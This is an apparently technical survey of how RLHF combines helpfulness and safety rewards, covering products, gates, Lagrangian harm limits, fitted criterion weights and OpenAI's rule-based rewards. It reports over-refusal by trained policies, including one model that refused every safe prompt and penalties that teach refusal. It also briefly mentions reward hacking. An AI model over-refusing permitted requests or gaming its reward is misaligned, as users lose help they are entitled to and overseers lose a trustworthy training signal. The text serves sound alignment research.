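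The independence assumption applies to judgments of a given prompt and response. Helpful responses can still be more harmful on average, but for a particular response, knowing a judge's verdict on helpfulness must not help predict the verdict on harm. Two near-duplicate criteria would violate the assumption, and the sum would penalize the same fault twice. If the judgments overlapped completely, the chance of passing both would be the smaller of the two probabilities, so the correct rule would be to take the minimum.

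The reference scores, rather than weights, set the balance between the terms. If the helpfulness reference is low, the helpfulness term flattens early and training concentrates on harmlessness. In experiments that combined the two properties, Wang and colleagues used the starting model's median score on each as the reference when picking the best of several samples. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

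The experiment used about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models with 220 million parameters each, then used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 at several KL strengths. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weightings. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often at every KL level. Wang and colleagues attribute its advantage near the starting policy, where reward hacking is limited, to the logical AND. Further from the starting policy, the baseline deteriorated and the gap widened.

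This is good evidence against adding raw scores, although the test somewhat favors the transformation because a win is defined as a logical AND and the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Wang and colleagues tried each half of the transformation separately on helpfulness alone. Centering alone changed nothing, as the tilting formula predicts, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw score.

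### Products, minimums, gates and strict priority

A **product** of scores between 0 and 1 limits how far one score can make up for another. A response with a safety score of 0.1 can never score above 0.1 overall. OpenAI has multiplied helpfulness by safety. The product ranks responses in the same order as its logarithm, which is the transformed sum if the scores are probabilities of being good, but the two train differently. Raising the product from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to its logarithm. With $\beta=1$, this increase doubles the response's relative probability if the reward is the logarithm, but raises it by only about 1% if the reward is the product. A plain product therefore gives little incentive to improve very poor responses. It also treats its factors alike, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that symmetric rules can drift toward whichever score is easier to raise.

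The **minimum** counts only the lowest score. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats it as the worst-case alternative to the weighted sum, which is by far the more popular rule. Under the minimum, a high score can't make up for a low one, but improving any score except the lowest earns no credit, so (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) tie. Qiu and colleagues study a related rule, Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each objective. Unlike the weighted sum, it can reach every Pareto optimal policy even if policies are deterministic. The minimum and Tchebycheff scalarization both depend on the scores having comparable scales.

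A **threshold gate** on safety gives no credit for extra safety above the threshold. Just below the threshold, an increase of 0.01 in the classifier's output can switch on the entire reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends rewarding secondary behaviors only if the answer is correct. It also warns that a gate that is closed for nearly every response provides no signal, and suggests giving partial credit, doing supervised training beforehand, or starting with easier tasks.

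**Lexicographic order** ranks responses by safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties, much as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only if their first letters match. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain that no single number can represent this order if both scores are continuous. Each safety level would need its own interval on the number line to hold all the helpfulness levels, and there are too many safety levels for the intervals to fit without overlapping.

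Standard expected utility theory rules out such preferences through its continuity axiom, under which a small enough risk of a bad outcome is always worth taking for some gain. Shakerinava and colleagues replace it with a "Safety First" axiom, under which any nonzero chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so helpfulness would have little effect on the ranking under this standard. In the cleaning-products example, strict priority ranks the refusal first at 0.99, the vague answer second at 0.95 and the careful answer third at 0.90.

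*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that maximize the first reward, then maximize the second without reducing the first. For language models, *SPA* (2025) describes fully optimizing harmlessness before turning to helpfulness as infeasible, and instead builds the priority into preference pairs. Another workaround is to treat all safety scores above some level as equal, which turns strict priority into a threshold.

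### Why the harmful answer can still beat the refusal

The table applies a product and a gate to the example, leaving out the rubric to keep the arithmetic simple. A sigmoid maps the reward model's score to a helpfulness score between 0 and 1. The gate returns this helpfulness score if the probability of "safe" is at least 0.15, and otherwise returns that probability. The last two columns show possible fixes.

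| Response | Helpfulness (sigmoid) | Probability safe | Product | Gate at 0.15 | Gate with a floor of −1 | Product, safety squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful answer | 0.881 | 0.90 | 0.793 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.713 |
| B: harmful answer | 0.953 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.100 | −1.000 | 0.010 |
| C: refusal | 0.047 | 0.99 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| D: vague answer | 0.500 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.451 |

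Both original rules break the tie between the careful and harmful answers by a wide margin, but both rank the harmful answer above the refusal. The minimum gives the same rewards as the gate here. Under the gate, the GRPO advantage is −0.99 for the refusal and −0.84 for the harmful answer, so training discourages the refusal slightly more than the harmful answer.

This happens because these rules treat a low helpfulness score and a low safety score as equivalent failures. The harmful answer scores 0.10 on safety and the refusal scores 0.047 on helpfulness, so the refusal ranks lower. The 0.047 also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to all the model's scores on this prompt would raise the refusal's helpfulness to 0.119 and put the refusal ahead under both rules.

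One fix is to give responses that fail the gate a fixed reward below anything a passing response can earn. With a floor of −1, the harmful answer's advantage falls to −1.57 and the refusal's rises to −0.08. The floor should not be much lower than necessary, because the classifier makes mistakes. With a floor of −1, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering carefully once the classifier wrongly flags more than about 44% of careful answers. With a floor of −10, that happens at about 8%, so a harsh penalty can teach over-refusal.

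Another fix is to give safety a larger exponent in the product, which is the same as giving it a larger weight in the sum of logarithms. Any exponent above about 1.31 scores the refusal above the harmful answer on this prompt.

Choosing a better reference for helpfulness also works. Subtracting a reference score between about −2.7 and −0.8 before the sigmoid makes the product rank the careful answer first, then the vague answer, the refusal and the harmful answer. The refusal's score of −3 is too low a reference. It gives the careful and vague answers helpfulness scores of 0.993 and 0.953, so the vague answer ranks first because its safety score is slightly higher. Wang and colleagues warn of this early flattening when the reference is too low.

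### A limit on average harm is a weight

Instead of choosing a weight for safety, a developer can set a limit on harm. Let $c(x,y)$ be the cost of a response, for example its probability of being unsafe. The problem is to maximize the usual KL-penalized reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this limit into a penalty. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that the solution is the starting policy tilted by

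$$r_\lambda(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)$$

This is a weighted sum again, with the multiplier $\lambda$ as the weight on safety. The developer chooses the acceptable level of harm, $\tau$, and binary search can find the $\lambda$ that meets it, because raising $\lambda$ never increases the tilted policy's expected cost. If the limit is binding, the correct $\lambda$ makes the expected cost exactly $\tau$. The result assumes bounded scores and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit.

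During training, the usual approach is to alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the harm limit and falls once the policy is within it; $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each of several constraints. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* finds the multiplier before training the policy, which avoids alternating between updates to the two.

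A constraint on the average does not exclude any particular response. With the example's reward-model scores, equal starting probabilities, $\beta=1$ and a cost of one minus the probability of "safe", $\lambda$ has to be about 4.25 to keep the expected cost at 0.15. The careful answer then has a probability of 78.9%, but the harmful one still has 7.2%. Removing responses that fail the 0.15 gate and tilting the rest would reduce the harmful answer's probability to 0%.

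Averaging costs across prompts also lets safe responses offset unsafe ones, a problem that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". In its example, costs above zero are unsafe, and a policy gives two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adopted the average constraint because guaranteeing safety for every possible response is difficult.

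Peng and colleagues penalize $\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)]$ instead, so that very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. In the example, this penalty is 2.5. They compared their method with Safe RLHF on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. The average costs were close, at −13.85 for their method and −12.50 for Safe RLHF, but 3.9% of their model's responses broke the limit, against 9.4% for Safe RLHF. These figures come from the same cost model that was used in training. GPT-4, a separate judge, rated 72% of their model's responses safe, against 51% for Safe RLHF.

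Averaging costs before clipping them at the limit lets low-cost responses offset high-cost ones. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, average first and penalize $\max(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,0)$, where $d$ is the limit. With costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, the average is −2.5 and the penalty is zero, whereas clipping each cost first would give an average penalty of 2.5. Their fixed multiplier $\lambda$ guarantees that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. With rewards up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the multiplier must be at least 100, although they use a moderate value in practice. They reject enforcing the limit on every response because optimizing against the worst case would be brittle.

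In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) tighten the constraint on average cost by adding a multiple of the cost's standard deviation, then test the finished model on held-out prompts. This guards against an estimate of the average that is too low by chance, but the guarantee covers only expected cost, so individual responses can still exceed the limit. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues constrain every response and report nearly 100% safety, but the resulting model is more conservative.

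## Fitted weights tested against human judgments

The theory describes how a set of weights affects the policy, but not how to choose the weights. Developers can set them by hand, or collect human judgments and find the weights whose combined scores best match those judgments. Most studies of fitting measure agreement on a fixed set of responses and never train a policy on the combined score.

### How the fitting works

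The simplest method is regression on ratings. People rate a set of responses, each source scores the same responses, and least squares finds the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_i\Big(s_i-b-\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x_i,y_i)\Big)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the rating of response $i$. This suits rubric judges and classifiers better than reward models, whose arbitrary offset for each prompt enters the fit as noise.

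Fitting the weights to pairs of responses removes the offset. Let $d_k=r_k(x,y_c)-r_k(x,y_r)$ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score on source $k$. Logistic regression applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k d_k$ and fits only the weights. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\,m-\sum_k w_k d_k)$, penalizes a pair only when this sum is below a margin $m$. The logistic loss keeps falling as the sum grows past any margin, but at a shrinking rate.

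Suppose a person prefers the careful answer in the cleaning-products example to the harmful one. The careful answer's leads are −1.0 on the reward model, 0.8 on the classifier and 0.2 on the rubric. With all weights at 1, the total lead is zero, so the hinge loss with a margin of 1 is 1. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the square of this loss changes the weights to 0.80, 1.16 and 1.04, and the careful answer now leads by 0.34. Doubling either the classifier's weight or the rubric's would also have put the careful answer ahead, so more pairs are needed to determine the three weights.

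A small network can also set different weights for each prompt. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, popularized this design. One part of the model scores a response on several objectives, and a three-layer gating network uses the prompt to set a weight for each objective. The gating network has far more parameters than a single set of weights, and the weights it produces are harder to inspect.

### How many labels it takes to beat equal weights

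The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the classic warning about fitted weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). If the predictors all point in the right direction and are on the same scale, an equally weighted sum often predicts new cases about as well as a sum with fitted weights. It can do better if the weights were fitted to few cases.

Choosing between fitted and equal weights involves a trade-off between two errors. In a regression with $K$ weights and $n$ labels, estimating the weights adds roughly $K\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error on new cases, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. Equal weights avoid this error but add a fixed error $B$, because they ignore real differences in importance. Fitted weights are therefore more accurate when $n$ exceeds roughly $K\sigma^2/B$. Pairwise agreement does not follow this formula exactly,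 but the same trade-off applies.

*EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides the quality of e-commerce writing, such as product descriptions and customer-service replies, into 37 abilities. About 15 of these apply to any one of its 69 tasks. Three language models scored each ability from 0 to 10, and retail workers compared pairs of responses. The main fit used 18,780 pairs on which the workers were unanimous.

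Their method fits one global set of weights to all the pairs, then a set for each category of tasks, then a set for each task. At the last level, the weights for task $t$ are

$$\mathbf{w}_t=\arg\min_{\mathbf{w}\ge 0}\;\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_t}\max\big(0,\,1-\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{d}_p\big)^2+\mu\,\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_{c(t)}\rVert^2$$

The first term is a squared hinge loss over the task's pairs $\mathcal{P}_t$ (OpenAI earlier used a hinge loss to fit its rule-based rewards). The second pulls the task's weights toward those of its category, $\mathbf{w}_{c(t)}$, with strength $\mu$. Before fitting, Liang and colleagues divide each ability's leads by their standard deviation so that the strength of the pull doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

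On held-out prompts, the total with equal weights matched the annotators' judgments on 82.52% of pairs. Global weights raised agreement to 85.15%, category weights to 87.09% and task weights to 88.96%. A single overall score from the same three judges, not split by ability, reached 78.54%.

These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of the fitted weights. Liang and colleagues chose the strength of the pull using the same held-out pairs on which they report results. Unanimous pairs are also easier than most. On 39,321 pairs with only a majority preference, task weights reached 77.31% and equal weights 72.71%, so the advantage shrank from 6.4 to 4.6 points. The equal-weight baseline also averages raw scores. Almost every model scores near 10 on correct emoji use, while scores for keeping to a length limit vary widely, so the effective weights are far from equal. The comparison does not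 include an average of standardized scores, which Dawes would have used.

The trade-off was clearest when Liang and colleagues discarded most of the labels. The table gives agreement in percent. Its second column is the number of pairs per task divided by 15.5, the average number of abilities per task.

| Pairs per task | Pairs per task weight | One global set | Separate fit for each task | Task fit pulled toward shared weights |
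|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.7 | 83.45 | 78.45 | 84.04 |
| 21 | 1.4 | 84.50 | 80.41 | 85.36 |
| 52 | 3.4 | 85.11 | 84.00 | 86.62 |
| 105 | 6.8 | 85.06 | 85.99 | 87.26 |
| about 218 (all) | 14 | 85.15 | about 88.6 | 88.96 |

Weights fitted separately for each task start well below the 82.52% of equal weights and overtake it somewhere between 1.4 and 3.4 pairs per weight. Dawes's finding that equal weights can beat fitted ones therefore holds for a developer who has a few dozen labels and fits each task separately. It doesn't hold for the global weights, because even the smallest sample provides about 760 pairs for 37 weights, or about 20 per weight. The global fit also stops improving early, because its remaining error comes from differences between tasks, which more labels cannot fix.

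Pulling each task's weights toward shared weights gave the best result in every row. The best strength for this pull fell from 3 with 11 pairs per task to 0.03 with all the pairs, so the shared weights matter most when labels are scarce. A high total label count doesn't guarantee useful data for every weight. In 81 of 1,069 combinations of task and ability, no pair of responses differed by more than half a point on the ability, so the pairs provide almost no information about the right weight.

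Two more flexible functions, given the same ability scores, did worse than the weighted sum with task-specific weights. A small neural network reached 86.91% and boosted decision trees reached 86.46%.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted far more weights per dataset. They asked 21 language models to compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and to pick an overall winner. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons (excluding two judges severely biased toward one position). Much of the disagreement between judges therefore seems to come from how they weight the attributes, and weights are easy to change.

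For each of 17 datasets, Cao and colleagues used logistic regression to fit new weights to the reference labels, which came from people, AI systems or benchmarks. Average accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The baseline was the judge's own overall verdict, so this result does not show that fitted weights beat equal ones. The average gain falls from 5.5 points to 4.0 without one dataset in which style is almost enough to predict the label.

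The effect of label count is similar to that in *EcomWriteBench*. With 32 labels per dataset, about one for every three weights, the fitted weights did worse than the judge's own verdicts for two of the four judges in a closer test. With 256 labels, they did better for all four, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. Most of the 87 weights add little. Keeping only the six attributes with the largest weights preserved 70% to 87% of the gain from the full training set, although choosing those six required the full fit.

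Label noise can matter more than the choice of fitting method. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten judges score 2,000 answers on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. The target ratings came from a language model playing 14 personas, including a child and a professor, so the "human" preferences are simulated. They measured fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the combined score explains.

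| Combination | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression baseline | 0.544 |
| Sum of a fitted curve per judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

A linear fit of ten judges on 1,600 training examples is unlikely to overfit much. But $R^2$ also penalizes a combined score for having the wrong scale, which doesn't affect which response ranks first, so part of the improvement over the plain mean may not change rankings. Replacing the rating of one random persona with the average of all 14 raised the $R^2$ of the fitted curves from 0.575 to 0.695, a larger gain than any learned combination achieved over the mean.

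### Weights on a new task

Liang and colleagues tested whether fitted weights carry over to tasks without labels. They left out one task at a time, fitted weights to the others, and tested them on the missing task. Across 68 tasks, equal weights agreed with annotators on 82.59% of pairs, global weights on 84.64% and category weights on 84.84%. The gain from global weights is about two points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0), and the further gain from category weights is too small to distinguish from zero. Global weights can therefore be used on a new task, but most of the benefit of fitting depends on having labels for that task.

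This setting also favors transfer, because the tasks share one industry, one set of judges and one scheme of abilities. Across the more varied datasets in *JudgeProfile*, even the sign of a weight can change. Verbose responses tend to win in Nectar, a set of AI-labeled comparisons, and to lose in PPE Best-of-K, which takes its labels from benchmarks. A verbosity weight fitted on one would therefore have the wrong sign for the other. Equal weights have the same problem, because someone still has to decide whether verbosity counts for or against a response.

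### Weights derived without preference labels

A language model can judge the importance of criteria directly, but it does so poorly when it has to assign numbers to a whole rubric at once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model compare two criteria at a time, showing it each pair in both orders. If the model picks criterion $i$ as more important both times, the entry $a_{ij}$ in a matrix is a fixed ratio $\alpha$ and $a_{ji}$ is $1/\alpha$. If it rates the two as equal, or its answer changes with the order, both entries are 1.

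If some set of weights fits every comparison, then $a_{ij}=w_i/w_j$, and for $K$ criteria

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}a_{ij}w_j=\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_i=K\,w_i$$

The weights are therefore an eigenvector of the matrix, with eigenvalue $K$. When the comparisons contradict each other, the largest eigenvalue exceeds $K$. If it exceeds $K$ by too much, the model repeats its comparisons with access to the earlier judgments.

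In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the capital of France. One response is correct but has no heading or friendly closing, while the other is wrong but has both. With equal weights, the correct response scores 0.33 and the wrong one 0.67. If the model ranks correctness above the heading and the closing, ranks those two equally, and $\alpha$ is 3, the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The correct response then scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4.

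Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks of response pairs with known preferences, using the same criteria and verdicts for all methods. It beat equal weights on every benchmark, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points and by 2.6 on average. Asking the model for all the weights at once gained only about 0.2 points over equal weights on average and did worse on two benchmarks. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which gave the new method some advantage. The number of comparisons per round grows with the square of the number of criteria, so a rubric with ten criteria needs 90.

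The distribution of a criterion's scores offers another basis for weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, trained a reward model to score responses on ten safety rules, using ratings from Llama 3 70B. They noticed that rules with widely spread ratings predicted human preferences less accurately. On one dataset, the correlation between a rule's accuracy and the entropy of its ratings was −0.96. Entropy, $H_k$, is zero when a rule gives every response the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. Their weights are

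$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},\qquad \tau=2$$

This is a mild adjustment. If ratings take 11 possible values, the largest possible weight is only about 3.3 times the smallest.

Entropy weights scored 88.5% on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 86.0% for an ArmoRM-style gating network, 85.5% for equal weights and 84.2% for random weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one group of prompts that a model should refuse, where accuracy was 91.9% with entropy weights and 79.4% with equal weights. With a different base model, entropy weights scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%, but random weights also beat equal weights, at 80.6%.

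The theoretical argument for entropy weights is weaker than these results. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent gives almost no weight to a rule that fails to separate good responses from bad ones. They treat high entropy as a sign of such a rule, but a high-entropy rule can separate them perfectly. If half the responses are good, a rule that gives 1 to every good response and 0 to every bad one is perfectly accurate and has the highest entropy possible with two ratings. The case for the method therefore depends on the observed correlation. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports this correlation with a smaller rating model (−0.94) and with 20 rules (−0.89), but all the tests used safety rules.

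### When better weights add little

A stated weight can also fail to give a criterion its intended influence because judges separate good responses from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this separation the criterion's gain, $\Delta_k$. It is the judge's average score for responses that really meet criterion $k$, minus the average for those that do not. Meeting the criterion adds $w_k\Delta_k$ to the total on average, so a weight of 2 on a criterion with half the usual gain has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a criterion with the usual gain. The effective weight $w_k\sigma_k$ includes all the spread in a score, including noise, while the gain includes only the difference associated with meeting the criterion.

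Fan and colleagues tried making all the gains equal, but this made the rankings less accurate. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, even though they used the true labels to compute the correction. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores, much as z-scoring magnified the meaningless safety differences between limericks.

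They then compared equal weights, the benchmark's official importance weights, and weights from a small network trained with a hinge loss. They tested each in ten settings, pairing two judges with five ways of transforming scores. The learned weights beat equal weights in nine settings, by 0.4 to 5.2 points. The official weights did worse than equal weights in four settings, the same in two, and better in four.

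The percentages move in steps of 0.19 points, which implies about 520 groups, so four of the nine gains amount to only two or three groups. The largest gain came with yes-or-no scores, where unequal weights can break ties that a simple count leaves. The test's "right order" ranks responses by how many criteria each truly meets, counting every criterion equally. Official weights depart from that order by design, so their losses do not show that people disagree with them.

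*From Structure to Validity*, by Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), has the strongest evidence that weighting matters little. Qian and colleagues held expert-written criteria and the judges' verdicts fixed and changed only the aggregation method. With one judge, a plain weighted sum agreed with the preference labels on 73.20% of pairs, and the three alternatives scored between 72.20% and 72.60%. With a second judge, the weighted sum scored 73.00% and the alternatives between 71.33% and 73.27%. Changing the criteria had larger effects. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, criteria that a model wrote from the prompt alone gave 58.57% accuracy, and the paper's search procedure for better criteria raised this to 64.29%.

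The plain sum in that test was already weighted, because a language model had rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5. The alternatives either combined criteria through a hierarchy or reduced the weight of correlated criteria. Yang and colleagues tested reducing the weight of correlated criteria against equal weights and found an average gain of about 1.7 points. The two results are compatible if rough importance weights capture most of the available gain and refinements add little.

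The much larger gain in *EcomWriteBench* probably reflects its different criteria. Whoever writes a rubric for a single prompt has already left out what doesn't matter. Broad abilities such as tone and format apply to many tasks, and their importance varies between a product listing and a reply to an angry customer. Improving the judge's verdicts can also help more than improving the weights. Replacing Mistral 7B with the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B raised Fan and colleagues' share of correctly ordered groups from 75.30% to 84.89%, whereas learned weights usually added less than two points.

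### Agreement on fixed responses and training

Yang and colleagues also used their weights as rewards, training three small Qwen models with GRPO. These models did better on every test than models trained with equal weights. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 33.8% to 37.7%. But higher agreement did not always lead to a better policy. The scheme that reduces the weight of correlated criteria had beaten equal weights on all six preference benchmarks, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it won 55.5% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, another chat test, while the one trained with equal weights won 56.2%.

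A fit can learn only from the differences in its pairs, and a policy under optimization can produce responses unlike any of them, which is an obvious risk for safety. The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least in Sprejer and colleagues' fitted curves. Raters may still care about harm, because if nearly all the responses in a dataset are harmless, the harmlessness score barely varies and explains little. A small fitted weight would then do no damage on that dataset, but it would barely penalize a policy that found a harmful way to score well on everything else.

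Agreement with human judgments depends only on which response has the higher total score, while KL-penalized training also depends on how much higher it is. Doubling every weight therefore changes the optimal policy without changing agreement.

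## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: from fitted weights to a trained model

The best-documented case of using fitted weights to train a policy comes from OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which included unsafe requests. They added a weighted sum of safety criteria to its score, trained models on the total with PPO, and compared them with models trained on human safety labels.

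### Rules for three kinds of request

The example content policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each kind of request one of three responses. The model should comply with ordinary requests and ones that only touch on a harmful topic, such as summarizing a historical event that involved hate speech. It should answer a request for malware with a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. It should give users who talk about harming themselves a soft refusal, which acknowledges their emotional state and encourages them to seek help but does not provide methods.

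Mu and colleagues broke these responses down into 21 yes-or-no statements, called propositions. For example, a proposition might state that the response contains a short apology, criticizes the user, or includes disallowed content. A rubric judge, called the grader, answers "yes" or "no" to each proposition, and the probability of "yes" becomes a feature of the response. In their experience, language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy.

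Ranking rules then use the propositions to order responses by preference, and the order depends on the type of request. For example, encouraging the user to get professional help is required in a soft refusal but counts against a hard refusal. The rules define five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable but free of disallowed content, illogical, and disallowed. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of its propositions, rescaled so that the five class probabilities add up to one. These five probabilities are also features, which brings the total to 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

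### Fitting the weights

The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpful-only reward model's score, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ is its weight. The reward model's own weight stays at 1, so the fit expresses the safety weights in that model's units and needs no separate normalization. A developer who switched to a reward model with a different scale would have to fit the weights again.

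The fit minimizes the average hinge loss over pairs of responses that the rules rank. A pair adds to the loss only when the better response's total reward, including the reward model's score, exceeds the other's by less than 1 or falls below it.

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the reward model scores a working program 2.0 and an ideal refusal 0.5. This example uses only two features, the probability that a response is ideal and the probability that it is disallowed. These are 0.90 and 0.02 for the refusal, and 0.02 and 0.90 for the program. With both weights at zero, the loss is 2.5. With weights of 1 on "ideal" and −1 on "disallowed", the refusal's score rises by 1.76 relative to the program's, which puts it 0.26 ahead. The order is now right, but the loss is still 0.74. At weights of about 1.42 and −1.42, the lead reaches 1 and the loss reaches zero.

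Weights ten times as large would also give zero loss, but they would outweigh the reward model. Mu and colleagues therefore penalized large weights, using the strongest penalty that did not increase ranking errors on held-out data. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the safety part should affect the total no more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style.

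People labeled very little of the data. Researchers marked each proposition as true or false for 518 responses (268 for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals), then rewrote the grader's prompts by hand to fix its mistakes. They used these labels to tune the grader and did not use them directly to fit the weights.

OpenAI fitted the weights on synthetic responses to 5,871 prompts and held out another 880. Each prompt had four responses. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one response with the harmful content. A helpful-only model wrote each response to have specified traits, and automatic filters, including the grader, checked that it did. The traits determined the ranking, so nobody had to compare the responses. OpenAI also used the ideal responses for supervised fine-tuning before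 reinforcement learning.

About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. If the two faulty refusals tie, each prompt provides five ranked pairs, so 300 prompts provide 1,500 pairs for about 20 weights, or around 75 pairs per weight. The full *EcomWriteBench* fit had 14 pairs per weight, although OpenAI's pairs overlap when they come from the same prompt. OpenAI's weights are also easier to fit than weights for workers' preferences, because they reproduce an order that researchers had written down in advance.

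Developers can check the fit before any training by counting how often a worse response outscores the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of held-out comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, the helpful-only reward model alone did not separate ideal refusals from faulty ones or from harmful answers.

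### Why the human-data model first refused everything

For the comparison model, annotators who knew the content policy used the same prompts and rated four responses to each from 1 to 7. Their ratings became comparisons that made up only about 1% of a reward model's training data. The first policy trained on this reward model refused so readily that it got a perfect safety score but also refused every safe prompt in the evaluation.

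The policy refused too many safe requests because the training data had too few examples of bad refusals. The annotators' instructions called for diverse responses but did not specify how many safe prompts should include a refusal as a poor response, and only a third did. As a result, examples of good refusals outnumbered examples of bad ones by three to one. The reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers, so the policy lost little reward by refusing.

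Mu and colleagues fixed this by replacing one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. All their reported comparisons use the corrected data. Rule-based rewards avoid this failure because they penalize refusals of safe requests directly during training, rather than relying on a reward model that might not learn the penalty.

### Results

The largest models were about the size of GPT-4 but were trained on a greatly reduced mix of data. The table gives percentages for three versions. Researchers on the team did the human evaluation without knowing which model wrote each response. Mu and colleagues took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 198 harmless prompts with alarming words from XSTest.

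| Training | Human evaluation: not unsafe | Human evaluation: not over-refusing | F1 of the two | WildChat: not unsafe | XSTest: not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
| Human safety data | 100 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 99.5 |

Rule-based rewards have the highest F1 in the human evaluation, but this comparison makes the helpful-only model look safer than it is. The percentages and standard errors are consistent with about 330 responses per model, but the evaluators marked only 70 prompts as requiring a hard refusal, so most of the responses counted in the safety score were probably answers to safe prompts. On WildChat's unsafe prompts, almost a third of the helpful-only model's responses contained disallowed content.

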